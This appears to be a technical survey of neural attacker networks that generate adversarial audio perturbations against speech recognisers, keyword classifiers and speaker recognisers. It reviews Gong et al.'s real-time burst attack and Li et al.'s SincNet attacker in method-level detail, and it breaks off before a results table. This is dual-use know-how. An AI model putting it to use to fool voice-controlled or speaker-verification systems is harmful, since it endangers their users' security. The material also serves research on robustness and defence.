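# Attacker networks that generate perturbations for speech systems in real time

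## Speech models, adversarial perturbations and how they are measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small signal that an attacker adds to an input so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, while a person notices little or nothing. In speech, the signal is a faint sound, and the victim model (the one the attacker wants to fool) may transcribe sentences, spot commands or recognise voices. Researchers first computed these sounds with a slow search that they had to repeat for each recording. An attacker network, also called a generator, replaces the search. After being trained once, it produces a perturbation for any speech input in a single forward pass, or one run through the network. An attacker could use it to disrupt a voice-controlled device, and a speaker could use it to stop a nearby microphone from yielding a usable transcript.

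### Three kinds of victim

A speech recogniser transcribes whole sentences. DeepSpeech, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper recur in this literature. A keyword classifier picks one label from a short list. In *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) attacked a keyword classifier that takes one-second clips and chooses among ten commands, such as "yes", "stop" and "left". The classifier correctly labelled 88.7% of its validation clips.

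A speaker recogniser analyses the voice rather than the words. *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) divides these systems into identification, which names the speaker, and verification, which checks a claimed identity. *Fooling End-to-End Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples* (Kreuk, Adi and colleagues, 2018) attacks a typical verification system. A user enrols with a few utterances, a network turns each one into a vector (an embedding), and the system averages the vectors. When someone later claims to be that user, the system embeds the new utterance and accepts the claim if the angle between its vector and the stored average is small enough. Older systems made the comparison with statistical mixture models. According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), the field has since moved to neural networks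 such as x-vectors and ECAPA-TDNN.

Digital speech is usually sampled 16,000 times a second, and many systems condense it before passing it to a neural network. They cut the waveform into overlapping frames of 20 to 25 milliseconds and take the Fourier transform of each frame to measure the energy at each frequency. They then group the frequencies into bands spaced roughly as the ear separates pitch (the mel scale) and take logarithms. Often they also apply a cosine transform and keep only the most informative coefficients, which are called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). An attacker who wants to alter the waveform has to work back through all of these steps. Kreuk and colleagues avoided this by perturbing the features and then reconstructing a waveform from them.

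Speech recognisers also differ in how they convert frames to text. DeepSpeech uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. For each of 50 frames a second, the network outputs a probability for every letter, the space and a "blank" symbol. To turn a string of frame labels into text, CTC merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so "a a b blank blank b" becomes "abb". Many strings can reduce to the same sentence, and the sentence's probability is the sum of theirs. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum, so it is low when the model assigns the correct sentence a high probability. CTC caught on because the training data doesn't have to mark when each letter was spoken.

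In an encoder-decoder recogniser such as Whisper, the encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, and the decoder writes the text one piece at a time, using those vectors and the text it has already produced. An early wrong word can therefore cause errors in later words, which does not happen under the CTC rule. The model's loss sums the negative log-probability of each correct piece given the pieces before it.

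### Finding a perturbation for one recording

Write x for the recording, y for the correct output, f for the victim and L for its loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's problem as a constrained maximisation:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the limit on its size. The bars stand for a measure of that size, most often the largest change to any single sample (the maximum norm) or the square root of the summed squared changes (the L2 norm). The attacker keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the parameters to lower it.

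Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a tiny δ can have a large effect because neural networks are nearly linear. In a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with n even though the budget ε stays fixed, and n is 16,000 for one second of speech.

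Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) follows directly from this:

1. Run x through the victim and compute the loss.
2. Run the calculation backwards to get the gradient, which gives the effect of each sample on the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, multiply by ε, and add the result to x.

That takes one forward and one backward pass, which was enough for Kreuk and colleagues to cut one verification model's accuracy from 87.5% to 25.75%.

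Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same move in smaller steps. After each step it clips the perturbation back inside the budget, then computes a new gradient, because the network is only roughly linear and the best direction changes along the way. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same image and kept reaching nearly the same loss. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based method would do much better, and PGD became the usual standard for comparison. Their experiments were on images, so the case for using PGD as the standard in speech relies partly on analogy.

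Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turn the problem round. They fix the wrong answer they want and look for the smallest perturbation that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c·g(x + δ)

The function g is zero or below exactly when the victim outputs the chosen answer. Carlini and Wagner's best version subtracts the chosen class's raw score from the highest raw score among the other classes and replaces negative results with zero. The constant c sets how much weight the attack's success gets relative to keeping the perturbation small. If c is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner searched over 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 forward and backward passes per image. They add that 1,000 steps per value would nearly always have come close to the same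 result.

In their 2018 speech attack, Carlini and Wagner used the CTC loss of a chosen sentence as g. The procedure starts with a high cap on the perturbation's loudness, runs gradient steps until DeepSpeech outputs the sentence, then lowers the cap and repeats until it finds no solution, for at most 5,000 steps. It succeeded for every pair of recording and target sentence they tried. One example took about an hour on a single graphics card. Gong and colleagues quoted that figure in 2019 when they argued for training a network instead. It slightly overstates the time needed, since ten examples could run in parallel and take a few minutes each, but that is still long for a few seconds of speech.

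The search must be repeated for every recording because the gradients depend on x. Attackers who have no gradients and probe the victim with trial inputs must also start again each time. To perturb a single one-second clip, Gong and colleagues' search kept 10 candidates over 75 rounds, which took roughly 750 runs of the victim. This report calls such methods per-example optimisation and contrasts them with attacker networks, which are optimised once, during training.

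### Who knows what, and what counts as a win

All three gradient methods assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the victim's parameters and gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, but the term covers different levels of access. Gong and colleagues assumed unlimited queries and access to the victim's confidence scores, and called the setting "semi-black box". An attacker with less access can build or borrow a surrogate model, compute the perturbation on it, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the victim. Kreuk and colleagues made perturbations on one verification model and tested them on another with different training data and different features. Accuracy fell from 81.55% to 58.93%, a much weaker effect than they got with white-box access.

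A targeted attack tries to cause a specific wrong output, while an untargeted attack tries to cause any wrong output. Whether an untargeted attack is useful depends on the attacker's goal. It is enough for someone who wants a private conversation to be transcribed as gibberish, but Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks on transcription mostly uninteresting, because misspelling one word does an adversary little good.

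Perturbations can also be universal or input-specific. An attacker computes a universal perturbation in advance and adds the same sound to every input. An input-specific perturbation depends on the speech it accompanies or on the speech just before it.

### Measuring the damage

The standard measure for transcription is word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. Insertions can push it past 100%. If someone says four words and the recogniser writes five wrong ones, the four substitutions and one insertion give a WER of 125%. In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) recorded a WER of 100.9% for a PGD attack on DeepSpeech, compared with 11.3% with no attack.

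The error rate also depends on how it is averaged. Dividing total errors by total words gives long sentences more weight, while averaging the error rates of individual sentences weights every sentence equally. For one attack at its strongest setting, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) report in *Hearing the Unspoken* an error rate of 35.6% by the first method and 49.6% by the second.

Studies of attacks on classifiers report a success rate, but they define it differently. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) uses 100% minus the victim's accuracy on perturbed speech. By that definition, an attack on Gong and colleagues' keyword classifier would have an 11.3% success rate before any perturbation, because that is the classifier's normal error rate. Gong and colleagues count only the clips on which the prediction changes. For targeted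 attacks, *FoolHD* (2020) counts the recordings that the victim assigns to the chosen speaker, and Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful only if the transcript matches the target sentence letter for letter.

### Measuring the size

The commonest measure of size is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the energy of the speech with the energy of the perturbation:

SNR = 10·log₁₀(‖x‖² / ‖δ‖²) decibels

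A higher ratio of speech energy to perturbation energy, expressed in decibels (dB), means a smaller perturbation. At 20 dB the ratio is 100, so the perturbation has 1% of the speech's energy. Amplitude is proportional to the square root of energy, so the perturbation's root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude, a kind of average level, is 10% of the speech's. At 40 dB, the perturbation has 0.01% of the speech's energy and 1% of its RMS amplitude.

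Other studies compare the peak amplitude of the perturbation with that of the speech. Chiquier and colleagues cap this ratio at 0.008, which is 20·log₁₀(0.008), or about −42 dB. The perturbations in Carlini and Wagner's speech attack averaged −31 dB, a ratio of about 0.028.

The −42 dB figure compares the peak amplitudes of the perturbation and the speech, while SNR compares their average power. The same cap therefore allows different SNRs, depending on how far each signal's peaks rise above its RMS amplitude. Suppose the speech peaks at ten times its RMS amplitude. A perturbation that stays at its cap of 0.008 the whole time then has an RMS amplitude of 8% of the speech's, and the SNR is only about 22 dB. If the perturbation also peaked at ten times its RMS amplitude, the SNR would be 42 dB. *Adversarial Example Attacks against ASR Systems* (Zhan, Tan and colleagues, 2022) incorrectly gives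 Carlini and Wagner's peak figures as an SNR of 15 to 45 dB.

Even two SNRs may not be comparable, because they can be measured over different lengths of audio. Xie and colleagues compute theirs over only the speech that the perturbation covers. If a three-second perturbation measured this way has an SNR of 20 dB, and the full recording is twelve seconds of evenly loud speech, the SNR over the whole recording is 26 dB, although the audio sounds the same.

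All of these numbers are poor measures of what people hear. Perceived loudness grows far more slowly than energy, the ear is more sensitive to some frequencies than to others, and a loud sound can hide a quieter one close to it in pitch and time (masking). Some studies therefore also report PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), an algorithm that compares the altered speech with the original and predicts the score listeners would give it, up to 4.5. PESQ scores can differ sharply between attacks with nearly the same SNR. In *Learning to fool the speaker recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), one attack scored 4.20 at 57.2 dB and another 3.16 at 56.8 dB.

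Tests with human listeners are rarer. Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, had 200 volunteers judge 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips. The rank correlation between SNR and their judgements was 0.18 or 0.26, depending on the form of the question, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. SNR probably matches listeners' judgements better for speech perturbations, because some of the music clips had a changed pitch or speed, and subtracting such a clip from the original leaves a huge "noise" even when the two sound alike. Perturbations designed around human hearing can still be noticeable. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used masking to hide perturbations that they had also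 made robust to distortion, and listeners could pick out the clean recording 89% of the time.

### Two meanings of "real time"

The first meaning of "real time" is speed. The real-time factor is processing time divided by the duration of the audio, and a system with a factor below 1 keeps up with speech. Li and colleagues' attacker network has a factor of 0.042 on an ordinary processor, so it processes ten seconds of speech in 0.42 seconds. Chiquier and colleagues needed 3.13 seconds to run ten steps of PGD on two seconds of speech, a factor of about 1.6, so PGD at that speed falls further behind as the speech continues.

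The second meaning concerns the information available to an attacker of live speech, who can use only sound already heard and alter only sound still to come. Gong and colleagues write this causal constraint as a formula in which the perturbation at time t may depend only on the samples x₁ to x₍t−d−1₎, where d is the delay for computing the perturbation and playing it. The constraint forces a trade-off, because an attacker who waits longer learns more about the utterance but has less of it left to disturb.

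A faster computer does not remove this constraint, as an experiment by Chiquier and colleagues shows. They computed PGD perturbations from speech already heard and applied them to the speech that followed, ignoring the time PGD took to compute them. The algorithm, victim and peak cap were the same as in the attack that had reached a WER of 100.9%, but the WER was only 20.5% because the perturbations had been fitted to the earlier speech.

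Whether an attacker faces both demands depends on where the perturbation enters. Software between a microphone and a recogniser can hold the audio back for a moment, perturb it and pass it on, so it only needs to be fast. A loudspeaker in a room can't delay the speech, which reaches the victim's microphone directly. Li and colleagues' network adds a perturbation to the same speech the perturbation was computed from, so it suits only the software case. A universal perturbation meets both demands because it needs no computation at the time of use and no knowledge of what anyone is saying.

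## Training a network to replace optimisation, 2017–2019

Attacker networks were first developed for images, and the idea came from software that redraws photographs in the style of a painting. The original version of that software ran gradient descent on the pixels of every new photograph. A year later, another group trained a network that gave a similar result in one forward pass. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, likewise trained a network to generate adversarial perturbations instead of optimising each one separately.

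### One set of weights for every input

Per-example optimisation solves for a new perturbation δ each time. Training an attacker network g means choosing its weights θ once, so that the victim's average loss over a training set is as high as possible:

maximise the average of L(f(x + g_θ(x)), y) over θ, subject to ‖g_θ(x)‖ ≤ ε

The average runs over training pairs of an input x and its correct output y, and f, L and ε have the same meanings as before. A training step goes like this:

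1. Run x through the attacker network and add the resulting perturbation to x.
2. Run the sum through the victim, whose own weights stay frozen, and compute the loss.
3. Run the calculation backwards through the victim to get the effect of each part of the perturbation on the loss. PGD would use this same gradient.
4. Continue backwards through the attacker network to get the effect of each of its weights, and adjust the weights.

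PGD uses the gradient from step 3 to improve one perturbation, whereas here the gradient updates network weights that every later input shares. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, calls this method "amortized" because it spreads the computation for optimisation over many inputs. Amos also points out that ordinary per-example optimisation is a special case in which the "network" outputs its own weights whatever the input and trains on a single example. Training the same network on many examples produces a universal perturbation.

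A perfect search would find the best perturbation δ for each input, so no network could beat it on average. But real searches are imperfect, and a network can sometimes beat them.

After training, the attacker no longer needs the victim or its gradients. Baluja and Fischer note that their method can be faster than even FGSM, as long as the attacker network isn't much bigger than the victim.

### Three generators for images

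Baluja and Fischer trained their networks to minimise a sum of two terms. One was the distance between the original and altered images, multiplied by a constant β. The other was the distance between the victim's output on the altered image and the output they wanted. To build that output, they took the victim's class probabilities for the clean image, raised the chosen wrong class to 1.5 times the highest of them, and rescaled the result to add up to one. This kept the other classes in their original order, which they hoped would keep the changes to the image small. The training images needed no labels because the wanted output was built from the victim's own probabilities.

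The method was tested on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with a separate network for each target digit. The constant β sets how strongly training penalises changes to an image, though it does not rule out large ones. Lowering β from 0.010 to 0.001 raised the average success of one design from 69.1% to 95.9%, but the altered digits looked less like the originals.

In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) criticised earlier work for not limiting the size of perturbations, and added a limit. They multiplied the network's output, g(x), by the smaller of 1 and ε/‖g(x)‖, which shrinks any perturbation larger than the limit ε and leaves the others unchanged. Their network took 0.28 milliseconds per image against Inception-v3, an image classifier. It changed the classifier's prediction on 98.3% of images, with no pixel changing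 by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a discriminator, a second network that trains alongside the attacker network and learns to tell altered images from real ones. The attacker network, AdvGAN, has to fool both the victim and the discriminator. A further penalty, max(0, ‖g(x)‖ − c), is zero unless the L2 norm of the perturbation g(x) exceeds a chosen bound c. On MNIST the full method succeeded 98.3% of the time, compared with 91.1% without the discriminator and 86.2% with an objective close to Baluja and Fischer's. Poursaeed and colleagues had also tried a discriminator, for universal perturbations, but it made their results worse, so its value probably depends on the task.

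AdvGAN needed less than 0.01 seconds to perturb 1,000 images, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for a search in the style of Carlini and Wagner. These times exclude training, which took Baluja and Fischer hours when the target was a large image classifier. An attacker with one recording and no deadline would do better to run the search. Training a network is worthwhile when there are many inputs, or when even one must be perturbed immediately.

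Xiao and colleagues also attacked an MNIST classifier that Mądry's group had trained to resist perturbations. Its accuracy was about 93.7% under PGD, 91.69% under the slower search and 88.93% under AdvGAN. So an attacker network can beat a search in practice, although all three attacks failed on most images here.

#### Does the network use its input?

An attacker network can raise the average loss without responding much to each input. Baluja and Fischer found this when they moved to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Some of their networks redrew the whole image, while others produced only a perturbation to add to it. Two designs of the second kind in effect learned a universal perturbation, because they output nearly the same pattern for every photograph, such as a ghostly piece of a football in one corner.

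Poursaeed and colleagues found mixed results on whether seeing the input helps an attacker network. They trained some networks to take the image as input and others to take a fixed random pattern, which yields one universal perturbation. At the same size limit, perturbations computed from the image did much better against the classifier Inception-v3 (98.3% against 82.7%) and slightly better against VGG-19 (84.1% against 80.1%), but slightly worse against VGG-16 (80.8% against 83.7%). A network that sees the image could in principle output the universal pattern every time, so the shortfall on VGG-16 must come from training rather than a lack of information. An input-specific attacker network therefore needs to be compared with a good universal perturbation, because random noise is much easier to beat.

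#### Attacking other victims

The networks also transferred poorly to classifiers they had not trained against. One of Baluja and Fischer's networks succeeded on 82.5% of digits against its own victim, but on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four other classifiers. The success rate was 15.7% against one that had the same architecture as the victim and differed only in its random starting weights. When a network trained against three classifiers at once, its success rates against the two left out rose to 34.7% and 64.1%.

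Xiao and colleagues instead trained a surrogate model to copy the victim's outputs. When the surrogate was trained only on clean images, AdvGAN's attacks succeeded against the three MNIST victims 30.7% to 87.3% of the time. They then alternated between training AdvGAN against the surrogate and updating the surrogate with the victim's outputs for AdvGAN's latest images, which raised the success rate to between 90.1% and 94.0%. The attacker needs to query the victim throughout training but not afterwards.

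### Speech that is still arriving

All of these networks receive the whole image before they produce anything. Gong and colleagues wanted to disturb a spoken command while the person was still saying it. Earlier attacks on speech-command classifiers were far too slow for this. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates candidate perturbations, favouring those that work best. The attack made the classifier output a chosen wrong word 87% of the time, but took a median of 37 seconds for a one-second clip.

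Gong and colleagues state the problem as finding the least noticeable perturbation r that changes the victim's answer:

minimise m(r), subject to f(x + r) ≠ f(x)

Here m measures how noticeable the perturbation is, and the causal constraint applies to every value of r. Gong and colleagues address the trade-off between observing more audio and acting sooner with a network that keeps revising its planned perturbation as sound comes in. The network applies each part of the plan at its scheduled time, rather than picking a single moment to act.

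This can work only if the sound so far carries information about the best perturbation for the sound to come. They illustrate this with inputs of two values, x₁ and x₂, that fall into two clusters. In one cluster, raising x₂ pushes the input across the classifier's boundary, and in the other, lowering it does. Only after hearing x₁ does the attacker know which way to push x₂, even though x₂ is still unknown. Similarly, an attacker needs to predict only enough about the upcoming speech to choose a perturbation.

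They then recast the task as a partially observable decision process, a standard way to describe an agent that acts repeatedly without seeing the full state of its surroundings:

- The observation at time t is all the sound up to t.
- The action is the perturbation for a moment slightly later, after the delay d.
- The state is hidden, and so is the rule by which actions change it. It could be, for example, the current chance that the attack will succeed.
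- The reward is 1 if the victim's final answer changes and 0 otherwise, minus m(r).

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, is the usual tool for such problems. Here, however, the reward comes only once, at the end of the clip, so if the attack fails, the reward doesn't show which earlier actions were at fault. Gong and colleagues decided against using the victim classifier's confidence on the unfinished clip as an interim score, because its answers on half a word are unreliable.

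### Imitating a slow expert

The attacker network was then trained by imitation learning. A slow attack with access to the whole clip, called the expert, computes a perturbation for every training clip. The network learns to predict the expert's perturbation from the beginning of the clip alone. Every prefix becomes a training example with a known target, so the network no longer has to learn from a single reward at the end.

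Their expert uses differential evolution, a search that needs only the victim's confidence scores. They adapted it from *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), which used it to change the classification of 68.36% of a set of small photographs by altering one pixel in each. The search keeps a population of candidate solutions. Each round, it makes new candidates by adding the difference between two existing ones to a third, and a new candidate replaces an old one if it scores better.

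Gong and colleagues had two reasons to avoid gradients. Their semi-black-box setting ruled out using them, and the victim model's first stage computes MFCCs, which Alzantot and colleagues had described as impossible to differentiate efficiently. However, Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech did send gradients back through such a stage, which weakens the second reason.

Searching over all 16,000 samples of a clip would have been hopeless, so the researchers restricted the perturbation to five bursts of noise, each 0.01 seconds long and with a fixed amplitude. This left only the start times to choose. A candidate solution is a list of five times, and its score is the victim's remaining confidence in the original word. The researchers also justified the bursts on physical grounds, arguing that a very quiet perturbation would be lost on its way through a room and that a loudspeaker can't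 play isolated samples.

Each clip required about 750 runs of the victim (10 candidates over 75 rounds), so a training set of more than 20,000 clips required at least 15 million. Gong and colleagues built two versions, one for bursts with an amplitude of 0.1 and one for 0.5, where 1 is the highest amplitude the recording format can hold.

### The network and its task

The network cuts the incoming sound into frames of 160 samples, or 0.01 seconds. Four convolutional layers extract features from each frame by applying small learned filters along it. The features go to three recurrent (LSTM) layers, which keep a running summary of earlier frames so the network doesn't have to reprocess the clip from the start for each new frame. Two more layers turn the summary into five predicted start times.

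The attacker makes a new prediction every 0.01 seconds and immediately plays any burst whose predicted time is now or already past. It can't take back a burst once it has played. Updating 100 times a second instead of 16,000 makes the computation manageable but adds a delay of 0.01 seconds.

The network is trained to predict the expert's five times for a clip, whether it has received one frame or all hundred. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted times and the expert's. Early in a clip, the network minimises this loss by predicting the average of the expert's times over all clips that begin similarly.

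Amos distinguishes between training a network on the objective itself and training it on known solutions, which Amos calls regression. The three image generators used the first method, with the victim's response as the objective, and Gong and colleagues used the second. Regression can fail when a problem has several good solutions. Suppose two recordings of "stop" are nearly identical, and the expert places a burst at 0.3 seconds in one and 0.7 seconds in the other, with equal success. A prediction of 0.5 seconds minimises the squared error, but a burst there may do nothing. The loss also penalises errors of the same size equally, whatever their effect on the victim.

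Gong and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They write that a deterministic expert is preferable because a random search can stop at different answers for the same clip, and they measured how much their expert's answers varied with the random seed. Larger populations and more rounds would have reduced the variation, but the computation required grows in proportion to both. They accepted the variation because their expert could handle the burst constraint and didn't need gradients.

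### Results

The clips came from *Speech Commands* (2018). The dataset's creator chose the victim's ten words because they would be useful commands for connected devices and robots. Gong and colleagues trained the victim on 80% of the clips and divided that same 80% into training, validation and test sets for the attacker network. They kept the remaining 20% as a second test set that neither model had seen.

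| | Highest share of predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Expert, with the whole clip | 90.5% |
| Network, live, on clips used to train the victim | 43.5% |
| Network, live, on clips new to both models | 42.2% |

The network reached a little under half of the expert's best success rate, and 30% to 50% of the expert's rate for most burst amplitudes. It clearly outperformed random noise. The small drop on the second test set suggests that the attack does not rely on the victim having trained on the same clips.

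The 43.5% result used bursts at amplitude 1, the maximum. If the speech has an RMS amplitude of 0.1, five bursts at full amplitude, covering 5% of a one-second clip, carry about five times the energy of the speech, ignoring clipping. That is an SNR of −7 dB. Bursts at amplitude 0.1 would give an SNR of about 13 dB. Both perturbations are much larger than those used in later work on speech, because Gong and colleagues limited how long the noise lasts but not how loud it is.

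The choice of training amplitude mattered little. The expert tuned for quiet bursts did better below an amplitude of 0.23, and the one tuned for loud bursts did better above it, but the two networks trained on these experts differed much less. This helps an attacker who can't know how loud the noise will be when it reaches the victim's microphone.

The predictions were roughly the same at the start of every clip, changed little during silence, and shifted sharply once speech began. In one example, they settled only after half of the word had been spoken, by which time three of the five bursts had already played.

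### Where the success was lost

Having to act too soon causes little of the network's timing error, though that example suggests it is the main problem. Gong and colleagues measured how far the bursts were from the expert's times. The average error was 0.1135 seconds in live operation and 0.1091 seconds when they used the network's predictions after it had received the entire clip, a reduction of only 0.0044 seconds, or about 4%. The rest of the error comes from the network's failure to reproduce the expert's answers even with full information, and they concluded that a steadier expert and a better network would help more than a longer wait.

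An error of 0.11 seconds is eleven times the length of a burst. If the expert had chosen its five burst times at random over one second, an attacker who ignored the speech and always played five evenly spaced bursts would have missed those times by 0.134 seconds on average. The expert's times aren't random, so this comparison is only rough, but it suggests that the network had learned a fairly small part of what the expert was doing.

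Some of the timing error may be harmless, because if several sets of times work equally well, a network can choose a different good set and still fool the victim. Gong and colleagues compare live operation with full observation by timing error in seconds, not by success rate, so their figures explain the timing error better than they explain the drop from 90.5% to 43.5%. Testing the victim with bursts placed at the times predicted under full observation would have separated the two causes directly.

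They also compared the network with random noise but not with the best fixed set of five times, which would be the universal perturbation for this task. The network's predictions respond to speech, which shows that it uses its input. How much this adds to the success rate is unknown, and the image results are a reason not to assume it adds a lot.

Joe, Shin and Hamm (2022), in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models*, rebuilt the imitation method for other kinds of sequence, including medical records and motion-sensor readings. The rebuilt method reached between 24% and 94% of the success of an expert with access to future inputs. Their own attack, which forecasts the coming input and runs PGD on the forecast, reached 88% to 100%. That attack needs white-box access and fresh optimisation at every step, so they recommend the imitation method where speed matters most.

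### What the attack could not yet do

The bursts are audible even at low amplitudes. Gong and colleagues compare them to the buzz or interference of an ordinary loudspeaker, which might not seem suspicious, but they did not test this with listeners. The attacker also has to query the victim millions of times to build the training set.

They designed the attack for a loudspeaker in a room but tested it only by adding the bursts to recordings in software, which left out how sound weakens and distorts in air. The network also always received clean speech, whereas in a room its microphone would pick up its own bursts along with the voice. Xie and colleagues treat this interference as a basic limit on live attacks and assume that an attacker can't listen usefully once the perturbation has started.

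The victim model chooses one of ten words at the end of a one-second clip. A system that transcribes whole sentences has no fixed endpoint and a far larger set of possible inputs, so five well-timed bursts would have little effect on it.

Imitation was also largely a response to the black-box setting. If the attacker has access to the victim's gradients and the network outputs a waveform instead of burst times, the attacker can assemble the perturbation for a whole training clip, compute the victim's loss at the end, and backpropagate the gradient to every earlier output. The late reward is then no longer an obstacle, and the attacker doesn't need an expert to copy. Chiquier and colleagues trained their network for live speech this way two years later.

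## A five-block attacker network for speaker recognition, 2020

Li and colleagues' network perturbs speech that has already arrived. During training, they had full access to the system it attacks, a speaker recogniser called SincNet, so they could train the network on SincNet's response, as Baluja and Fischer had done with images. Gong and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, had to act before a word was over, and it learned from a slow expert because it had no gradients.

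SincNet suits this approach because its input is the raw waveform, so the gradient of the speaker scores reaches the audio samples without passing through an MFCC computation. Its first layer is a set of band-pass filters, each with only two learned parameters, the lowest and highest frequencies it lets through.

Li and colleagues used a copy of SincNet released by its author. It identifies which of 462 speakers is talking in recordings from TIMIT, a collection of sentences read aloud by Americans, and it gets the speaker wrong in 1.52% of the test sentences, or about 21 of 1,385. The test sentences differ from the training sentences, but the same 462 people read both, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack works on an unfamiliar voice.

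### A window of 23 samples

The attacker network is a chain of five convolution blocks. Each filter combines three values at a time, and the dilation is the spacing between them. At dilation 1 the values are neighbours, and at dilation 5 they are five samples apart. The five blocks have dilations of 1, 2, 5, 2 and 1. The blocks pass 32 channels from one to the next, each the output of a different filter. The network produces a perturbation and adds it to the original speech.

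A layer with three-value filters and dilation d widens the stretch of input behind each output by d samples on either side. Each sample of the perturbation therefore depends on

1 + 2 × (1 + 2 + 5 + 2 + 1) = 23 samples

of speech, eleven before it, eleven after it and the one it is added to. At 16,000 samples a second, that is 1.4 milliseconds. The network is also tiny. If its input and output have one channel each, the first and last layers have 96 weights apiece and the three in between have 3,072 each, which makes 9,408 convolution weights in all.

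A voice with a pitch of 100 Hz repeats its waveform every 10 milliseconds, so the window covers about a seventh of one cycle, which is too little to reveal who is speaking or which word they are saying. The network also has no memory and no information about position, so it gives the same 23 samples the same perturbation wherever they occur. The recording's overall level may also affect the result, however, because Li and colleagues normalise the audio before it enters the network and reverse this afterwards.

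The perturbation varies with the input waveform, but the network applies the same very local rule to every recording, much like an audio effect. PGD instead fits a perturbation to each utterance.

Li and colleagues' project page lists ten untargeted attacks on recordings of four speakers. SincNet could have chosen any of 461 wrong speakers, but it assigned seven of the ten recordings to one wrong speaker and the other three to another. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generative Network for Speaker Recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes universal perturbations that the same group built for SincNet. Ten examples of these, on the page *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generation for Speaker Recognition*, are spread over four wrong speakers. Samples of ten hand-picked recordings are weak evidence, but the errors caused by the "input-specific" network were, if anything,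 more uniform than those caused by the universal perturbations.

Deng, Ye and colleagues found that audio models, including those for speaker verification, rely mainly on features that are local in time. This may partly explain why such a short window is enough, although "local" could mean much longer than 1.4 milliseconds.

The network is small and needs only about 150 million multiplications per second of speech, which explains its real-time factor of 0.042 on an Intel i7-6700K desktop processor. Li and colleagues trained it on 200-millisecond pieces, but it accepts input of any length because it is purely convolutional. In principle, it has to wait for only eleven future samples, or 0.7 milliseconds, before it can perturb the current one.

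### Three losses

Training minimises a weighted sum:

L = L_speaker + λ_phn · L_phoneme + λ_norm · L_size

The obvious choice for the speaker term would be to lower the probability that SincNet gives the true speaker. Li and colleagues report that this fails, because almost no gradient comes back. The cause is the softmax, the last step of the victim, which turns raw scores x into probabilities:

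p_i = exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

Suppose the attacker network is trained to raise the usual training loss, −log p_y, where y is the true speaker. The gradient of that loss with respect to the true speaker's score is p_y − 1. If SincNet gives the true speaker a probability of 99.99%, that gradient is −0.0001, and the gradients for all the other speakers' scores add up to 0.0001. The attacker network starts with clean speech, where a good victim model is most confident.

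They therefore skipped the softmax and worked with the raw scores. The loss is the true speaker's score minus the highest score among the other speakers, or zero once another speaker leads. Until then, the gradients with respect to the two scores are 1 and −1, however confident the victim model is. They credit the idea to the Wasserstein GAN, a method for training image generators, but Carlini and Wagner had already used differences between raw scores in 2016. The targeted version, which subtracts the chosen speaker's score from the highest score, is the same as Carlini and Wagner's loss.

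Since the speaker loss drops to zero as soon as SincNet misidentifies the speaker, nothing pushes the perturbation further. This helps keep the perturbation small but leaves many recordings only just across the decision boundary. In the companion paper on universal perturbations, however, training for untargeted attacks keeps pushing until the wrong speaker leads by 10.

The phoneme term is the most original part. A phoneme is a unit of speech sound, such as the "s" in "stop". Li and colleagues ran both the clean and the perturbed speech through a pretrained phoneme recogniser and compared its output probabilities, p for the clean version and p′ for the perturbed one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

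L_phoneme = Σ_i p_i · log(p_i / p′_i)

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and it grows as the perturbation changes which sounds the recogniser detects. The aim was to make the speech sound better to people, but the measure is indirect, since a steady hiss can be clearly audible and still leave every phoneme recognisable. The recogniser also mislabels 26.4% of frames on ordinary TIMIT speech. It is needed only in training, so it adds no computation to an attack.

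The size term penalises only perturbations larger than a margin m, which Li and colleagues set to 0.01. They also initialised the last layer's weights and bias to zero, so the network produces no perturbation when training starts. They considered this important for keeping the perturbations small.

### What each loss contributed

The results on the test sentences, with SNR as the paper gives it, were:

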